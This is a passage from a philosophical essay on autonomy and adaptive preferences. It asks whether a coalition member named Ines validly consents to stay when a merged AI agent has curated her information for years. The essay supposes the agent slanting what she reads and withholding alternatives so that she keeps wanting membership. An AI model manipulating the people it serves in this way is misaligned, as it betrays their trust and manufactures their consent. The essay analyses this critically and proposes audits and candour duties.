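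The case is harder if Ines would turn down the workshop even after hearing of it. She would then prefer membership outright, rather than only as the best of several bad options, and philosophers disagree about what would make that preference her own.

### Her own endorsement

One obvious way to judge Ines's consent is to ask her whether she endorses her wish to stay. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt based his account of autonomy on second-order desires, the kind that Elster's character planners act on. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains it, a person acts autonomously when she wholeheartedly wants to be moved by the desire that moves her. A smoker who hates her craving is therefore not acting autonomously when she gives in to it. Ines meets Frankfurt's condition because she wants to stay and is glad to be someone who wants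 to.

The encyclopedia entry reports a difficulty in defining what it means to identify with a desire. If it means only admitting that one has the desire, the smoker identifies with her craving too. If it means approving of the desire, the test is too strict, because people disapprove of many traits that are fully their own.

Friedman's example of the obedient wife raises a worse difficulty for using the test on Ines: second-order desires can be as suspect as the desires they approve. *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* (Pettigrew, 2024) describes a gay man who grows up in a religious community that abhors his sexuality. Because relationships with men are closed to him, he comes to prefer relationships with women. The community also restricts what sort of person he can be, so he comes to prefer being a man with that preference, then to prefer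 being a man who prefers that, and so on, until his desires agree at every level. We could use third-order desires to check the second-order ones, but the third-order desires would need checking too.

This is why Enoch thinks full endorsement may show only how deep the shaping went. In the earlier example, a woman goes hungry so that her husband can eat more than he needs. If part of her rebelled, we would say that her society had not completely shaped her preferences. If nothing in her rebels, she is more autonomous by Frankfurt's test, which seems backwards. Enoch notes that Frankfurt's defenders could accept this result and say that no self remains that objects to the hunger, so her choice is as autonomous as any, and bad for other reasons. He finds this position depressing and would adopt it only if there were no alternative.

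Ines's case is similar in structure, though much less grim. If the agent had only made assigned work pleasant and left her ideas about a good life alone, she might have been a little ashamed of enjoying it, as people sometimes are of enjoying a bad television programme. But the agent also chose what she read about maturity, ambition and friendship, so she may have lost the standard that would have made her ashamed. We should expect her to feel no shame if the agent reshaped her thoroughly, but also if it didn't and she simply found a life she likes, so her lack of shame doesn't help us much in deciding which happened.

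The philosopher John Christman tried to improve on Frankfurt's account by considering a preference's history. In his 1991 version, roughly, a preference is autonomous if the person would endorse it after reflecting on how she came to have it. This is a better test for Ines because her sister could in principle show her a record of everything the agent showed her and everything it left out. If the record made Ines furious, that would count heavily against her earlier consent. But she might not mind, and might say that the agent had chosen well.

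But the agent may have shaped the attitudes that lead Ines to shrug. Enoch objects that Christman must also call the hungry woman autonomous once her oppression is deep enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists reply that the reflection itself must be free of distorting influences. That seems right, but we then need to know which influences distort reflection, and we can't learn that from Ines's endorsement.

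Endorsement still matters. When it is missing, something is wrong, and Enoch accepts inner conflict as one of several ways a preference can fall short. Outsiders should also be reluctant to set aside a person's considered approval. But an account based only on what Ines approves of gives us no way to detect an agent that is good at winning approval.

### The content of her preference

Perhaps, then, the hungry woman's preference is defective because of what she prefers. Malnutrition is so bad for her, and so unfair, that nobody could autonomously want it. On this kind of account, Ines's preference to have someone else find her work is not defective, since many sensible people share it and most employees live that way.

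Enoch gives three reasons to reject such accounts. First, if someone used unjust means to replace a person's bad preference with a good one, the new preference would still not be her own. Second, any preference, however strange, could be autonomous in some setting. A woman might go without food for her husband out of love, in a place where neither custom nor other people's expectations push her to do it. Third, much of what troubles us about the original example is that the woman lives in a society that teaches women to go hungry.

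Pettigrew supports the second reason with Virginia Woolf's Angel in the House, who takes the leg if there is chicken and sits in the draught if there is one. If a man in a fairly equal society had formed these habits by reflection, we might find him odd and rather admirable. We object to the Angel's preferences because of how she got them.

Another way to bring in content is to set requirements for the person's options. Terlazzo's *Adaptive preferences and children's options* argues that a preference is autonomous only if the person developed it after exposure to alternatives that were both live and valuable. A live alternative is, roughly, one she could seriously imagine taking up. If she had such alternatives, her choice deserves full deference even if it looks worthless to everybody else. Whether Ines's preference is autonomous therefore depends on what the agent showed her while her wants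 were changing. If the only independent life she could picture was lonely and full of paperwork, the alternative she had was not valuable.

Terlazzo's condition addresses much of what is worrying about curation, but a preference can also fail it when nobody did anything wrong. If Ines lived on a remote island where membership happened to be the only decent life, her wish to stay would fail the condition through bad luck. Even if we accept that, it would be strange to conclude that the agent on the island may not rely on her consent, when it has hidden nothing and offers her the best life available.

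### Injustice in the history of a preference

Enoch concludes that whether a preference is autonomous depends on its history. He proposes that a preference lacks autonomy if injustice towards the person who holds it helped to cause it in the appropriate way. He has in mind conditions that violate her rights or entitlements. The fox's change of heart passes this test because nobody owed him the grapes. If the grapes had been his and someone had moved them out of reach, his new indifference would not be fully autonomous.

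This is a sufficient condition for a lack of autonomy. A preference formed without injustice may still not be autonomous, because the person is deeply conflicted about it or because it rests on a false belief. So showing that the merged agent did Ines no injustice wouldn't by itself prove that her consent is valid.

The condition also comes in degrees. A preference is less autonomous the more serious the injustice was and the more it contributed to the preference. The effect on Ines's consent is slight if the agent left out one workshop in ten years and she came to like assigned work mainly because the work was good, but considerable if the agent chose nearly everything she read about independent life in order to keep her. Enoch also allows that a preference may still be autonomous if an innocent cause alone would have produced it. Ines might have tired of chasing customers by forty anyway,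 as many self-employed people do.

The words "in the appropriate way" exclude some causes. Enoch imagines that someone kidnaps him and keeps him for years in a room with a piano and little else. He learns to love playing and goes on playing after his release. The kidnapping caused this love, but the love seems none the worse for it, because the injustice of his captivity has nothing to do with why he took to the piano. Likewise, suppose the agent wrongly hid the workshop from Ines, and during those years she took on apprentices in the coalition and discovered that she loves to teach. Her love of teaching is her own, but this reasoning doesn't extend to her belief that she can teach only inside the coalition. Enoch admits that he can't state a general rule for telling such cases apart.

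His one exception to the criterion is that a person may make a preference her own by later endorsing it, perhaps with a full understanding of the injustice behind it. But the motives for this endorsement must not lack autonomy either, so a mild form of Frankfurt's regress returns. Ines's approval would count for more after a few months away with an independent adviser than it does over dinner, when her sister first brings out the old note.

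Enoch's theory might imply that hardly anybody's preferences are fully autonomous if it is combined with a demanding theory of justice. Enoch accepts that many may not be. He thinks this would be sad but not implausible, and that it would be a fact about the world and not a fault in his theory.

### What injustice would curation be?

Enoch's examples involve patriarchy, theft and lies. Nobody has robbed or threatened Ines, so anyone who applies his criterion to her case has to explain how the agent wronged her.

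Deception is one candidate. Enoch says that if the young musician gave up music because someone lied to her about her talent, her permission to take away her instruments might not fully count as consent. The agent told Ines no lies, but it may have used true statements to create a false impression, and she relied on it for a fair picture. An agent that she depends on for nearly all her information misleads her if it tells her only the gloomy stories about self-employment, though a stranger who did the same might not.

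The agent may also have wrongly narrowed Ines's options, which is the other way the musician could be wronged on Enoch's account. This is harder to establish. Nobody owed Ines a place in the workshop, and a newspaper that doesn't mention the workshop has taken nothing from her. She has a complaint against the agent only if the agent, unlike the newspaper, had a duty to tell her about it.

Both complaints therefore depend on what the agent owed her, which is most naturally called loyalty. A lawyer who doesn't tell his client about a good settlement because a trial would pay him more has wronged her, even if everything he says is true and she is delighted with him. An agent that selects what a member learns about leaving so that she will stay seems best described as disloyal.

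It doesn't cover every way membership might change her. If the agent assigned commissions only for efficiency and told her candidly about life outside, and she came to like the arrangement, then the agent wasn't disloyal. By Enoch's criterion, her new preference is no worse than the ones we all acquire from our jobs.

### Pettigrew's counterexamples

One of Pettigrew's two objections to the criterion is that good preferences can form under oppression. He imagines a gay man in a severely homophobic society who prides himself on solving his own problems. The man can't deal with street attacks and police intimidation alone, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists. At first he dislikes doing everything collectively. Over time, the shared work becomes a large part of what gives his life meaning, and he would now choose it even if he could end the homophobia by himself. He came to prefer collective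 action because injustice had ruled out acting alone, yet Pettigrew would hesitate to call the man's choices nonautonomous.

He also describes a society that thinks men are born wise and lets boys grow up without criticism, while it corrects girls when they are selfish or cruel. The men turn out badly and the women well. The women's upbringing is unjust because it treats them as lacking a moral sense that men supposedly have. But they end up with good values, and it seems wrong to say those values aren't theirs.

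Enoch could reply that the activist resembles the kidnapped pianist. Injustice brought him together with the other activists, and he then found out what working with them was like. This reply seems reasonable, but it makes the criterion depend heavily on the phrase that Enoch couldn't spell out.

### The circularity problem

The other objection is more serious for a merged agent. To apply the criterion, we need to know whether the system that shaped someone's preferences is unjust. That presumably depends partly on whether people in it get what they want. But if the system also made them want it, their satisfaction counts in its favour only if those wants are of the good kind. And on Enoch's account, whether they are of the good kind depends on whether the system is unjust.

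Pettigrew describes a society where the roles open to women involve caring for others and the roles open to men reward pursuing one's own interests. Women grow up moderately altruistic and men moderately self-centred, so everyone likes the role they get. Neither preference is bad in itself. We would hesitate to call the society oppressive if these preferences are sound, since it satisfies them. But if it is oppressive, the preferences aren't sound, and satisfying them doesn't justify it. Pettigrew stresses that the problem isn't a lack of information, and there may be no fact of the matter about which description is right.

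A merged agent could be exactly such a system. It can influence what its members want, and then give them that. Suppose Ines is fully satisfied, the coalition shaped her wants, and we hold two rules:

1. The coalition treats her justly if and only if the wants it satisfies are autonomous.
2. If the coalition treated her unjustly in shaping those wants, they are not autonomous.

Both rules hold whether the coalition is just and her wants are autonomous, or the coalition is unjust and her wants are not autonomous. We therefore can't use the rules to decide between these two cases, and further satisfaction won't help.

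Enoch anticipated part of this. He says we can't define the injustice as the same assault on autonomy it is supposed to explain, although an earlier violation of autonomy may count. He also needn't accept the first rule, since he speaks of rights and entitlements, which people can have regardless of what they want. A society that starves widows wrongs them even if it has taught them to like it. But it is less obvious which right a coalition has violated if it leaves its members well fed and busy.

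### Does a duty of loyalty break the circle?

A duty of loyalty could supply the missing right, provided that we can tell whether the agent has kept that duty without consulting the preferences in question. Suppose loyalty means acting in Ines's interests, and her interests are whatever she now wants. Then an agent that made her want membership and then provided it has been perfectly loyal, and the argument is circular again because it judges the agent by the preferences the agent shaped.

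So it is better to define the duty by the agent's conduct. The agent must not choose what Ines learns about leaving based on whether it will make her stay. It must tell her when her interests conflict with those of other members, and answer her questions about life outside as fully as it can. An auditor with access to the agent's records could check these things without asking Ines how she feels. If the agent broke one of these rules in her third year, it wronged her then, and her contentment at forty-four doesn't change that. This settles the case against the coalition, since at least one injustice now doesn't depend on what she wants.

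It settles less when the agent has kept all the rules. We then know the agent wasn't disloyal, but the two rules are still consistent with either answer unless we add that a coalition treats its members justly if it breaches no independent duty. That is a substantial claim about justice. Someone who thinks no single agent should have so much influence over a person's life, however honourably it behaves, will reject that claim.

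We could justify the agent's duty by what members would want, but it would then depend on their wants again. A better justification is that Ines depends on the agent and can't easily check its work. Doctors and lawyers owe candour for roughly the same reason, even if their patients and clients don't insist on it. If Ines waived the duty in her eighth year, the waiver's validity would depend on wants that the agent may already have shaped. It would be safest to ignore any waiver that a member gives after the curation has started, unless she has had independent advice. Whether Ines could agree before joining to let the agent change her is a further question about advance consent.

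Finally, the agent serves twenty thousand people and can't be loyal to each in the way a private delegate would be. It may have to give someone else a commission that Ines would like. But it still mustn't slant what she hears, just as a mediator with duties to both sides mustn't mislead either of them.

### How the preference formed

Pettigrew has since proposed an account of his own. Pettigrew (2026), in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, describes a range of mechanisms by which people form preferences, and asks which of them can support effective consent when unjust social forces are at work. A short version for general readers, the Blog of the APA's *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, explains the idea through examples. (The APA is the American Philosophical Association.)

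In one example, a guest admires an ornament and the owner offers it as a gift. The owner always wants others to have what they want, because her family punished her whenever she sought anything for herself. Her preference is sincere, which protected her better than pretending would have, since she could never slip up. Pettigrew thinks it is somewhat wrong for the guest to take the ornament, though less wrong than taking it without asking, and much less wrong than getting it by threats.

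In another case, a sick woman agrees to surgery that may cure or kill her. Everything around her, from films to school lessons, has taught her that only productive lives have value, and without the surgery she won't be able to work. She first forms a belief about what is valuable and then a preference to match. Pettigrew again thinks her consent isn't completely effective.

Holt's case is different. Holt never wanted children, but gives in to pressure from a partner and from a society that penalises childless people in many small ways. Raising the child changes how Holt sees it. Games that looked dull and repetitive now look like part of forming a bond. If Holt later agrees to have a second child, Pettigrew regards this consent as fully effective, even though injustice put Holt in a position to form the preference, because Holt formed it by paying attention to what raising a child involves.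 Pettigrew compares this with Iris Murdoch's story of a mother-in-law who thinks her son's wife vulgar, reflects on her more carefully, and comes to find her refreshingly simple.

Pettigrew attributes the difference to how free each mechanism leaves a person to make up her own mind. Threats leave her little room to do so. An information-poor environment may leave her room but not the resources she needs, such as other ways of thinking. Forced contact with something can leave her both the room and the resources.

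The newer account works well for the activist, since he came to value collective work by doing it. It is less clear how the account applies to the women with good values, whose society criticised and punished them when they behaved selfishly. If they became kind to avoid punishment, the account seems to count against preferences that Pettigrew had earlier defended. He could say that the punishments only made the women notice other people, and that noticing other people made them kind.

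### Two ways Ines might have changed

The account gives different verdicts on two histories that would leave Ines saying the same things at forty-four.

Suppose the coalition put some unfair pressure on her to give up choosing her commissions. The agent then assigned her a run of lacquered cabinets, a kind of job she had always turned down. She found them tedious for a year, but then began to see how the old makers had built up the surface, and to notice that she had spent her thirties choosing variations on the same oak table. She now likes being given work she would never have picked. This resembles Holt's case, and if she agrees to another year of assigned work, her consent is effective despite the initial pressure.

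Now suppose she has hardly thought about the work. She may have noticed that members who argue about their commissions tend to get worse ones, and found it easier to like what she gets. Or perhaps nobody has penalised her, but she has spent years reading about independent restorers who went bankrupt, and has concluded that wanting to choose one's work is a bit childish. The first case resembles the ornament example, and the second resembles the surgery example. Her consent cannot have its full effect in either case.

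The real Ines would probably be a mixture. Even in the favourable history, she consents to staying rather than leaving but has attended closely to only one of those options. Her love of lacquer may come from the lacquer itself, while her low opinion of independent work comes from the agent's selection. Her consent to being assigned cabinets would then be sounder than her consent to membership. Holt had at least lived without children as an adult, whereas Ines has worked alone but never shared a workshop.

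The agent can also influence what she attends to within the coalition. For example, it might give her the most absorbing commissions in the months when she seems restless. She would find real merits in that work, but it would be better than the work she usually gets. Attention also doesn't always seem to remove doubts about how a preference was formed. A hostage may study her captor for months and come to see good in him, but few people would accept her later agreement to live with him without suspicion. Pettigrew could answer that the hostage is also afraid, and that her fear leaves her little freedom. If so, we need to know what else was affecting a person while she was paying attention.

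Pettigrew's account doesn't fully avoid the circularity either. It sorts preferences formed under unjust pressure, so somebody must still establish that the pressure was unjust. He leaves open what to say about pressure from a just society or a non-social source, and it's unclear whether an AI agent's curation counts as social pressure. But the reason he gives doesn't seem to depend on injustice. We don't have to settle whether the coalition is just before asking whether Ines had the room and resources to make up her own mind, so his account is easier to apply to her than Enoch's.

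### What the agent may do with defective consent

If Ines's consent is seriously defective, the agent can't fully justify what it does with her money and work by pointing out that she agreed.

Enoch thinks that such consent loses force for everyone, including people who had no part in the injustice, though they may not know of the defect. A customer who buys a table that Ines restored, or a fellow member whose pension depends partly on her share, can hardly be blamed for assuming that her consent to membership is valid. The merged agent has less excuse, because it has the record of what it showed her. If it had only learned to repeat whatever coincided with members staying, it might not understand its own influence at all, and the people who run it would have to find out what that influence was.

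This doesn't mean the agent should remove Ines from the coalition. Enoch says that taking away a person's best remaining option, without fixing what made her other options so bad, adds insult to injury. Ines would lose her work and her friends to correct a wrong the agent did to her. It would be better for the agent to stop slanting the information she sees, tell her what it left out, and pay for an adviser independent of it. In the meantime, it could keep her affairs going but take no new step that needs her consent, such as moving the last of her savings into the pool.

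Massimo Renzo's *Defective Normative Powers* (2022) gives some support to the idea that a person can act on imperfect consent and still owe something, though it concerns a different defect. Renzo imagines a father who watches on a security camera as his estranged son takes money from the father's car. The father silently consents so that his son won't be a thief. Renzo thinks this removes the particular wrong of taking the money without consent, but that the son still acted disrespectfully because he didn't know about the consent. On Renzo's view, full consent requires the person who relies on it to be sensitive to what the other person has in mind. Without that sensitivity, the consent leaves a moral remainder, such as a duty to apologise, compensate or explain.

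An agent that had set out to keep Ines regardless of her wishes, by changing those wishes, would lack this sensitivity in an unusual way. It would constantly respond to her state of mind, but would treat it as something to adjust, not as a reason to stop. This stretches Renzo's argument beyond the cases he discusses. Still, a duty to explain and make amends seems about right for an agent that has done ten years of useful work for someone with permission it partly manufactured.

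Pettigrew (2024) asks a related question, whether a group should include adaptive preferences when it combines its members' preferences, and leaves it open. A merged agent has to answer this every day. If Ines's shaped wish for assigned work doesn't fully entitle the agent to assign her work, it would be odd to give that wish full weight in a policy of assigning more work to everyone. Leaving her out would be worse, because she would then have no say. The agent could give weight to what she would have wanted without its influence, as far as anyone can estimate that.

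### Why outsiders may still not remove her

Ines's sister might conclude that if the consent is defective, somebody should get Ines out. Enoch's argument partly supports this, though he calls his conclusion harsh and even dangerous. We normally leave people alone when they make poor choices because the choices are theirs. This reason weakens, and may vanish, to the extent that injustice produced the preference behind the choice. Enoch gives the example of helping a friend with a slightly foolish project. We have reason to help because the project is his, but less reason if he has it only because somebody wronged him.

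But even without that reason against interfering, the sister would need to show that removal would do Ines good, and Ines is healthy and busy and has friends. Forced removal would also be expensive and might well fail, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether injustice shaped her wish, and how much. Enoch adds that it can be wise to protect people's choices generally, even knowing that some don't strictly deserve protection.

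Most importantly, a court that discharged Ines from the coalition against her will would still violate her sovereignty, because it would take away her last word on where she works. Enoch thinks it very hard to deny that overriding the choice of someone like the Mormon wife violates her sovereignty, even if her consent lacks nonalienation. He left for later work the question of when other considerations might outweigh this.

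Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, distinguishes two ways a state could disrespect people by using Nussbaum's list of capabilities. She argues that forcing people to live by the list denies them the ability to act on their own convictions, and that even without force, the state disrespects them if it officially refuses to recognise their preferences as valuable. The distinction also applies to Ines. The sister could avoid the first kind of disrespect by leaving Ines where she is, and still commit the second by treating everything Ines says about her life as a symptom.

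Enoch's view avoids some of this, because it finds fault with the merged agent and not with Ines. He insists that calling a preference nonautonomous implies nothing about whether the person is responsible or fully an agent. His view also suggests that outsiders should direct their efforts at the merged agent. They can require it to open its records, forbid it to slant what members learn about leaving, and make it pay for independent advice. Ines would still make the final decision. The new rules might make her reading longer and duller, which is a real drawback but a small one compared with losing her home and work.

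Stricter rules about consent itself, such as a form that every member must sign each year, would be a doubtful alternative. In *Disconsents*, Levinson and Pozen (2026) survey American law from digital contracts and labour relations to criminal punishment, and find that it has come to rely more on consent while the conditions for meaningful consent have eroded. They conclude that reforming the consent rules alone will typically fail to protect vulnerable parties, and that the background conditions need attention too. Their cases don't include AI coalitions, but the same difficulty arises with Ines, who would sign the form sincerely every year.

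Enoch remarks that noninterference isn't always the safe option, and this applies when nobody knows whether a member's consent is sound. If outsiders leave Ines alone, the agent will go on choosing what she reads, and each further year of that will make it harder to find out what she would have wanted without it. If they intervene and turn out to be wrong about her, she will have lost very little if they only restrained the agent, but she may not be able to get her old life back if they removed her.

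## When the person who joined and the person who stays disagree

At thirty-four, Ines wrote that she would want to leave if she no longer chose her commissions, or if nearly everyone she saw was a member. At forty-four, with both conditions met, she thinks the note was a mistake. Both statements are sincere, so if her sister wants to respect Ines's judgment, she has to choose between the earlier judgment and the later one.

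We usually go by what a person says now. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. Most people think that someone of sound mind can likewise always release others from a promise they made to her, even if she once told them to ignore her if she tried. Ines is of sound mind, and she now knows from experience what membership is like.

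The main argument for her earlier judgment is that the merged agent had not yet influenced it. Suppose the general changed his mind and ordered a retreat after a night of reading dispatches, all chosen by an officer who wanted to go home. The troops should still retreat, because he is still the general, but someone should check whether the officer's selection misled him.

### The Russian nobleman

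Parfit also described a case in which the earlier judgment seems to take priority. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise not to agree, even if he asks her to. He tells her his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he does lose them and asks her to revoke the document.

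Parfit supposes that the husband is thinking clearly, so she can't refuse on the grounds that something is clouding his judgment, as Odysseus's crew could when they kept him tied to the mast while the Sirens sang. She can believe that he is unable to release her from her promise only if she thinks she made it to someone else, the young man she married. On that view, the man now asking is a later self, and her promise is like one made to a man, now dead, to help his children.

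This makes some sense on Parfit's view that personal identity depends on psychological connections, which can weaken over the years. He set no point at which a new self begins, and accepted that people might talk of new selves insincerely to escape their commitments. But he thought the wife could sincerely believe that a new self had begun.

If Ines had made her sister promise to get her out, her sister might feel bound in the same way. But two differences weaken the comparison. Ines never said that choosing her commissions was essential to who she was. And the Russian meant his document to benefit the peasants, who presumably still want the land, while Ines meant her note to protect only herself.

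*Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) found a problem with the original case too. If the older man is a different self, the younger man had no right to give away his inheritance, because on Parfit's view a promise binds only the self who makes it. If twenty years have made the wife a new self as well, she never made the promise.

Beck's objection is awkward for everyone in Ines's case because it applies to her membership agreement as well as her note. If she is now a different self, her younger self could neither decide that she should leave nor bind her to stay, so the coalition has to rely entirely on her present willingness, which her sister doubts. If she is the same person, the agreement and the note are both hers, and she may take back either.

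In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard replied to Parfit that people have practical reasons to regard themselves as the same agent over time, even if no deep metaphysical fact makes them so. This seems the better way to think about Ines, who has one body, one trade and plans for next year. She may therefore disown the note, but her sister can still ask whether something went wrong in how she came to do so.

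### Choices that change the chooser

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some choices can't be rational in the ordinary way. Strohmaier and Messerli explain in *Preference Change* that Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned otherwise and also changes her core preferences. The main example is having a first child. Under decision theory, a person should give each possible outcome a value, weight it by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. Paul thinks a prospective parent can't do this, because she can't imagine what being a parent will be like for her, and she can't learn it from statistics about other parents, which are too coarse. She also has to decide whether to go by her present preferences or the ones she would acquire.

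If joining the coalition was transformative, Ines's note has less authority, because she was judging a life she couldn't yet imagine. But leaving would probably be transformative by now too, so at forty-four she may be just as poorly placed to judge leaving.

Some philosophers think Paul exaggerates the problem. Dougherty and colleagues argue that people can learn from others how good an experience is without knowing what it feels like. Strohmaier and Messerli report evidence that people mispredict their future happiness about as often for ordinary experiences as for transformative ones. Ines's note may therefore have been no worse than her other guesses about her future. Other people's testimony could help her now, but most of what she hears about life outside reaches her through the merged agent.

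Paul's solution is to ask whether one wants to discover what the new life is like, including what one will come to care about. Ines could have joined for that reason, and she might then be satisfied with the discovery however it turned out. But a baby doesn't plan what its parents will come to value, whereas the agent may have steered Ines towards contentment. If it did, she has learned more about what the agent can do than about how membership affects her.

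### Autonomy when values change

Many accounts of autonomy require a person to endorse her preferences on reflection. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) asks when she has to endorse them. If it is enough to endorse a preference while she has it, an addict may count as autonomous. If she has to endorse it beforehand, many loving parents do not count as autonomous, because they once wanted no children. Ines now endorses her wish to stay but would not have endorsed it at thirty-four, so whether the wish counts as autonomous depends on when her endorsement is required.

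Pettigrew also gives a reason not to rely on later approval. He imagines being determined not to adopt a child until the government pushes him into it with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. He comes to love the child, and is glad when he learns what the government did. The nudges therefore pass Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's test of whether people approve of how they were influenced, but they still seem incompatible with autonomy. For the same reason, Ines's approval can't clear the merged agent.

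A compromise would be to give both of her judgments some weight. When a person's values change, Pettigrew favours treating her selves at different times as a group and averaging how much they value each outcome. Suppose that Ines at thirty-four would rate staying at 2 and leaving at 8, while at forty-four she rates them at 9 and 5. (The numbers are invented, and they assume that the two selves use the same scale.) If w is the weight of her younger self, the averages are

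staying: 2w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 7w

leaving: 8w + 5(1 − w) = 5 + 3w.

Leaving comes out ahead if w, the weight given to Ines's younger self, is more than 0.4. But if the agent made Ines even keener on membership, so that she now rated staying at 10 and leaving at 2, w would have to be more than 0.57. The agent could thus change the result by changing what she wants now. It would make sense to give less weight to a self that the agent has shaped, but we would need to know how much it shaped her.

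Ines could instead have bound herself in advance, with terms that ended her membership automatically once both conditions held. Pettigrew compares this to installing an app that cuts off social media after five minutes. Ines is directing her own life if autonomy belongs to the whole person, but if it belongs to each self, she is taking away an option that a later self would have chosen. This hardly matters with the app, because the later self only wants to scroll for another half hour. But Ines's later self might want to stay for thirty years, and Pettigrew offers no rule for deciding whose autonomy comes first.

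### Three things Ines could have agreed to

Some of this conflict disappears once we ask what Ines permitted when she joined. She could have agreed to any of three things:

- **Membership.** The agent may manage her money and assign her work.
- **Being changed by membership.** The agent may also alter what she wants.
- **Having her later contentment ignored.** If she says that she is happy to stay, others should get her out anyway.

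A person can agree to one of these without the others. She might accept that membership will change her but insist that her later self make the final decision.

Ines agreed to membership, but her note makes it hard to claim that she also agreed to be changed in any way the agent liked. She named two developments that would make her want to leave, so she can hardly have given the agent permission to make her welcome them. She comes close to asking others to ignore her later contentment, but she only wrote down what she would want and didn't tell anyone what to do.

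Her two judgments therefore have authority over different matters. At forty-four, she decides where she lives and works. But her later approval can't settle what she permitted the agent to do to her in the years before, which depends on what she agreed to at the time.

### Does foreseeing a change make it character planning?

Suppose a more candid coalition states in its terms that most people who join in their thirties stop wanting to choose their own work, that the agent selects what they read, and that the agent benefits when they stay. A recruit understands all this and signs. When she is content ten years later, the coalition argues that she chose to become this person, so her contentment is a case of character planning, which Elster thought mostly harmless.

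This argument wrongly equates accepting a change with seeking it. Pettigrew mentions people who value self-direction and dislike conformity but join the police, knowing that recruits nearly always become more conformist. Such a recruit wants the job and puts up with the change. Elster's Stoic, by contrast, sets out to want different things. The coalition's argument therefore fails for anyone who foresaw the change but joined for other reasons.

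The police recruit's foresight still matters. He has little to complain about if spending time with his colleagues gradually changes him, because he accepted that risk. But he didn't agree to let his sergeant throw away letters from his old friends.

Enoch briefly considers a more extreme case, in which someone deliberately arranges circumstances so that she won't be autonomous later. He finds the case complicated, but thinks that even she is not fully autonomous at the later time. If he is right, even perfect consent at thirty-four would not make Ines fully autonomous in wishing to stay at forty-four. The coalition could point to the permission she gave when she joined, but her contentment at forty-four would add little to it.

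It isn't clear how this fits Enoch's injustice criterion. If Ines validly agreed to the change, perhaps nobody wronged her. But Enoch allows that people can lose autonomy in other ways. Even so, an agent that only did what she clearly asked for would be much less at fault than one that changed her without permission.

### How specific does her permission have to be?

Requiring Ines to know what being changed would be like is too strict, because by Paul's argument hardly anyone could then consent to having a child or moving abroad. It seems more reasonable to require that she know what the agent could have told her, such as how members usually change, how the agent contributes to the change and how hard the change is to reverse. A coalition with twenty thousand members would have figures on much of this, though those figures should include the members who left.

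Actual terms would probably be vaguer, perhaps only a warning that membership may affect a person's preferences. The agent might then argue that Ines would have agreed to the particular change if it had asked her. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, defends a limited role for such reasoning. For example, a doctor may give an unconscious patient a blood transfusion partly because the patient would have consented. Enoch argues that hypothetical consent can serve nonalienation but not sovereignty, which requires having the actual last word.

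The patient couldn't answer, but Ines was conscious for most of those ten years and the agent could have asked her at any time. She might well have refused, since she cared about choosing her own work. If the agent justifies the change by what she would say today, it is relying on a view that the change itself produced.

A member's general permission to be changed can reasonably cover the ordinary effects of membership, such as new friends and new tastes. It shouldn't cover a deliberate effort to make her stop wanting to leave, or changes that make it harder for her to change her mind again. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* similarly counts the ability to revise one's goals as part of what matters, alongside getting what one wants.

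A coalition could make the permission more precise by setting a limit. Kanwal and Tran propose a maximum shift in any one period, δ, and a total budget, B. If dₜ is how far the system shifts a person's preferences in period t, then over H periods

dₜ ≤ δ for every t, and d₁ + d₂ + … + d_H ≤ B.

Suppose Ines allowed her preferences to be shifted by 1 a year and 4 in total. An agent that moved them as fast as possible would have to stop after four years and ask her for a new budget, but by then it would already have moved the preferences she would use to decide. After two renewals she could be 12 away from where she started, even though she had signed sincerely each time. The limit would protect her better if the total were always measured from the day she joined and she could raise it only after taking independent advice.

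### Self-binding directives in psychiatry

Some people with severe mental illness already give instructions that they expect to reject later. In a self-binding directive, a person asks clinicians to treat her during a future episode even if she refuses at the time. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that she signs it with a member of her treatment team and can't revoke it in the circumstances for which she wrote it. The Netherlands has had legal rules for such directives since 2008. But according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, few people there have completed one, and clinicians rarely base compulsory care on them.

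In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) surveyed people through a British charity. Of 932 respondents who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 77% thought self-binding directives were probably or definitely a good idea. The researchers analysed the written reasons of 565 respondents, of whom 82% were in favour, including one who wrote that a directive "gives back the power to me." Among these supporters, 89% said that illness distorts their thinking, while far fewer mentioned practical benefits such as a lower risk of suicide.

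The 65 people who rejected the idea often worried about practical problems, such as changing their minds while well and forgetting to update the plan. Twenty-six of them thought their judgment when unwell could still be valid. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human", and claimed the right to make bad decisions.

The sample may not represent everyone with the condition. Only 5.6% of the people on the charity's mailing list completed a questionnaire, and the respondents whose reasons the researchers analysed were mostly white British women. The question also began by saying that some people think such statements are a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement. Still, the survey shows that many people who have experienced a sharp change in their judgment want their earlier wishes to prevail.

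### Why the comparison fails for Ines

These directives generally work only if other people can recognise the illness. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* proposes that clinicians enforce one only after finding that the patient can't currently make decisions about treatment. Most respondents in the survey by Gergel and colleagues seemed to assume a requirement like this. Ines would pass any such test, because she understands her situation and can explain calmly why she wants to stay.

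Bipolar episodes also end. Many people who write a directive remember earlier episodes, and once an episode is over they can say whether the treatment was right. Ines had never been a member before she wrote her note, and her contentment isn't an episode she will recover from. If her sister got her out, Ines might eventually be grateful, but that might be only because she had adapted again, to life outside.

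A closer parallel would be a directive that applies to someone who is still competent. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* opposes psychiatric contracts for those patients that are meant to hold when the patient is most likely legally competent. Gergel and colleagues call ignoring a person's capacity the most controversial way to design a directive, so the support they found gives little backing for removing Ines.

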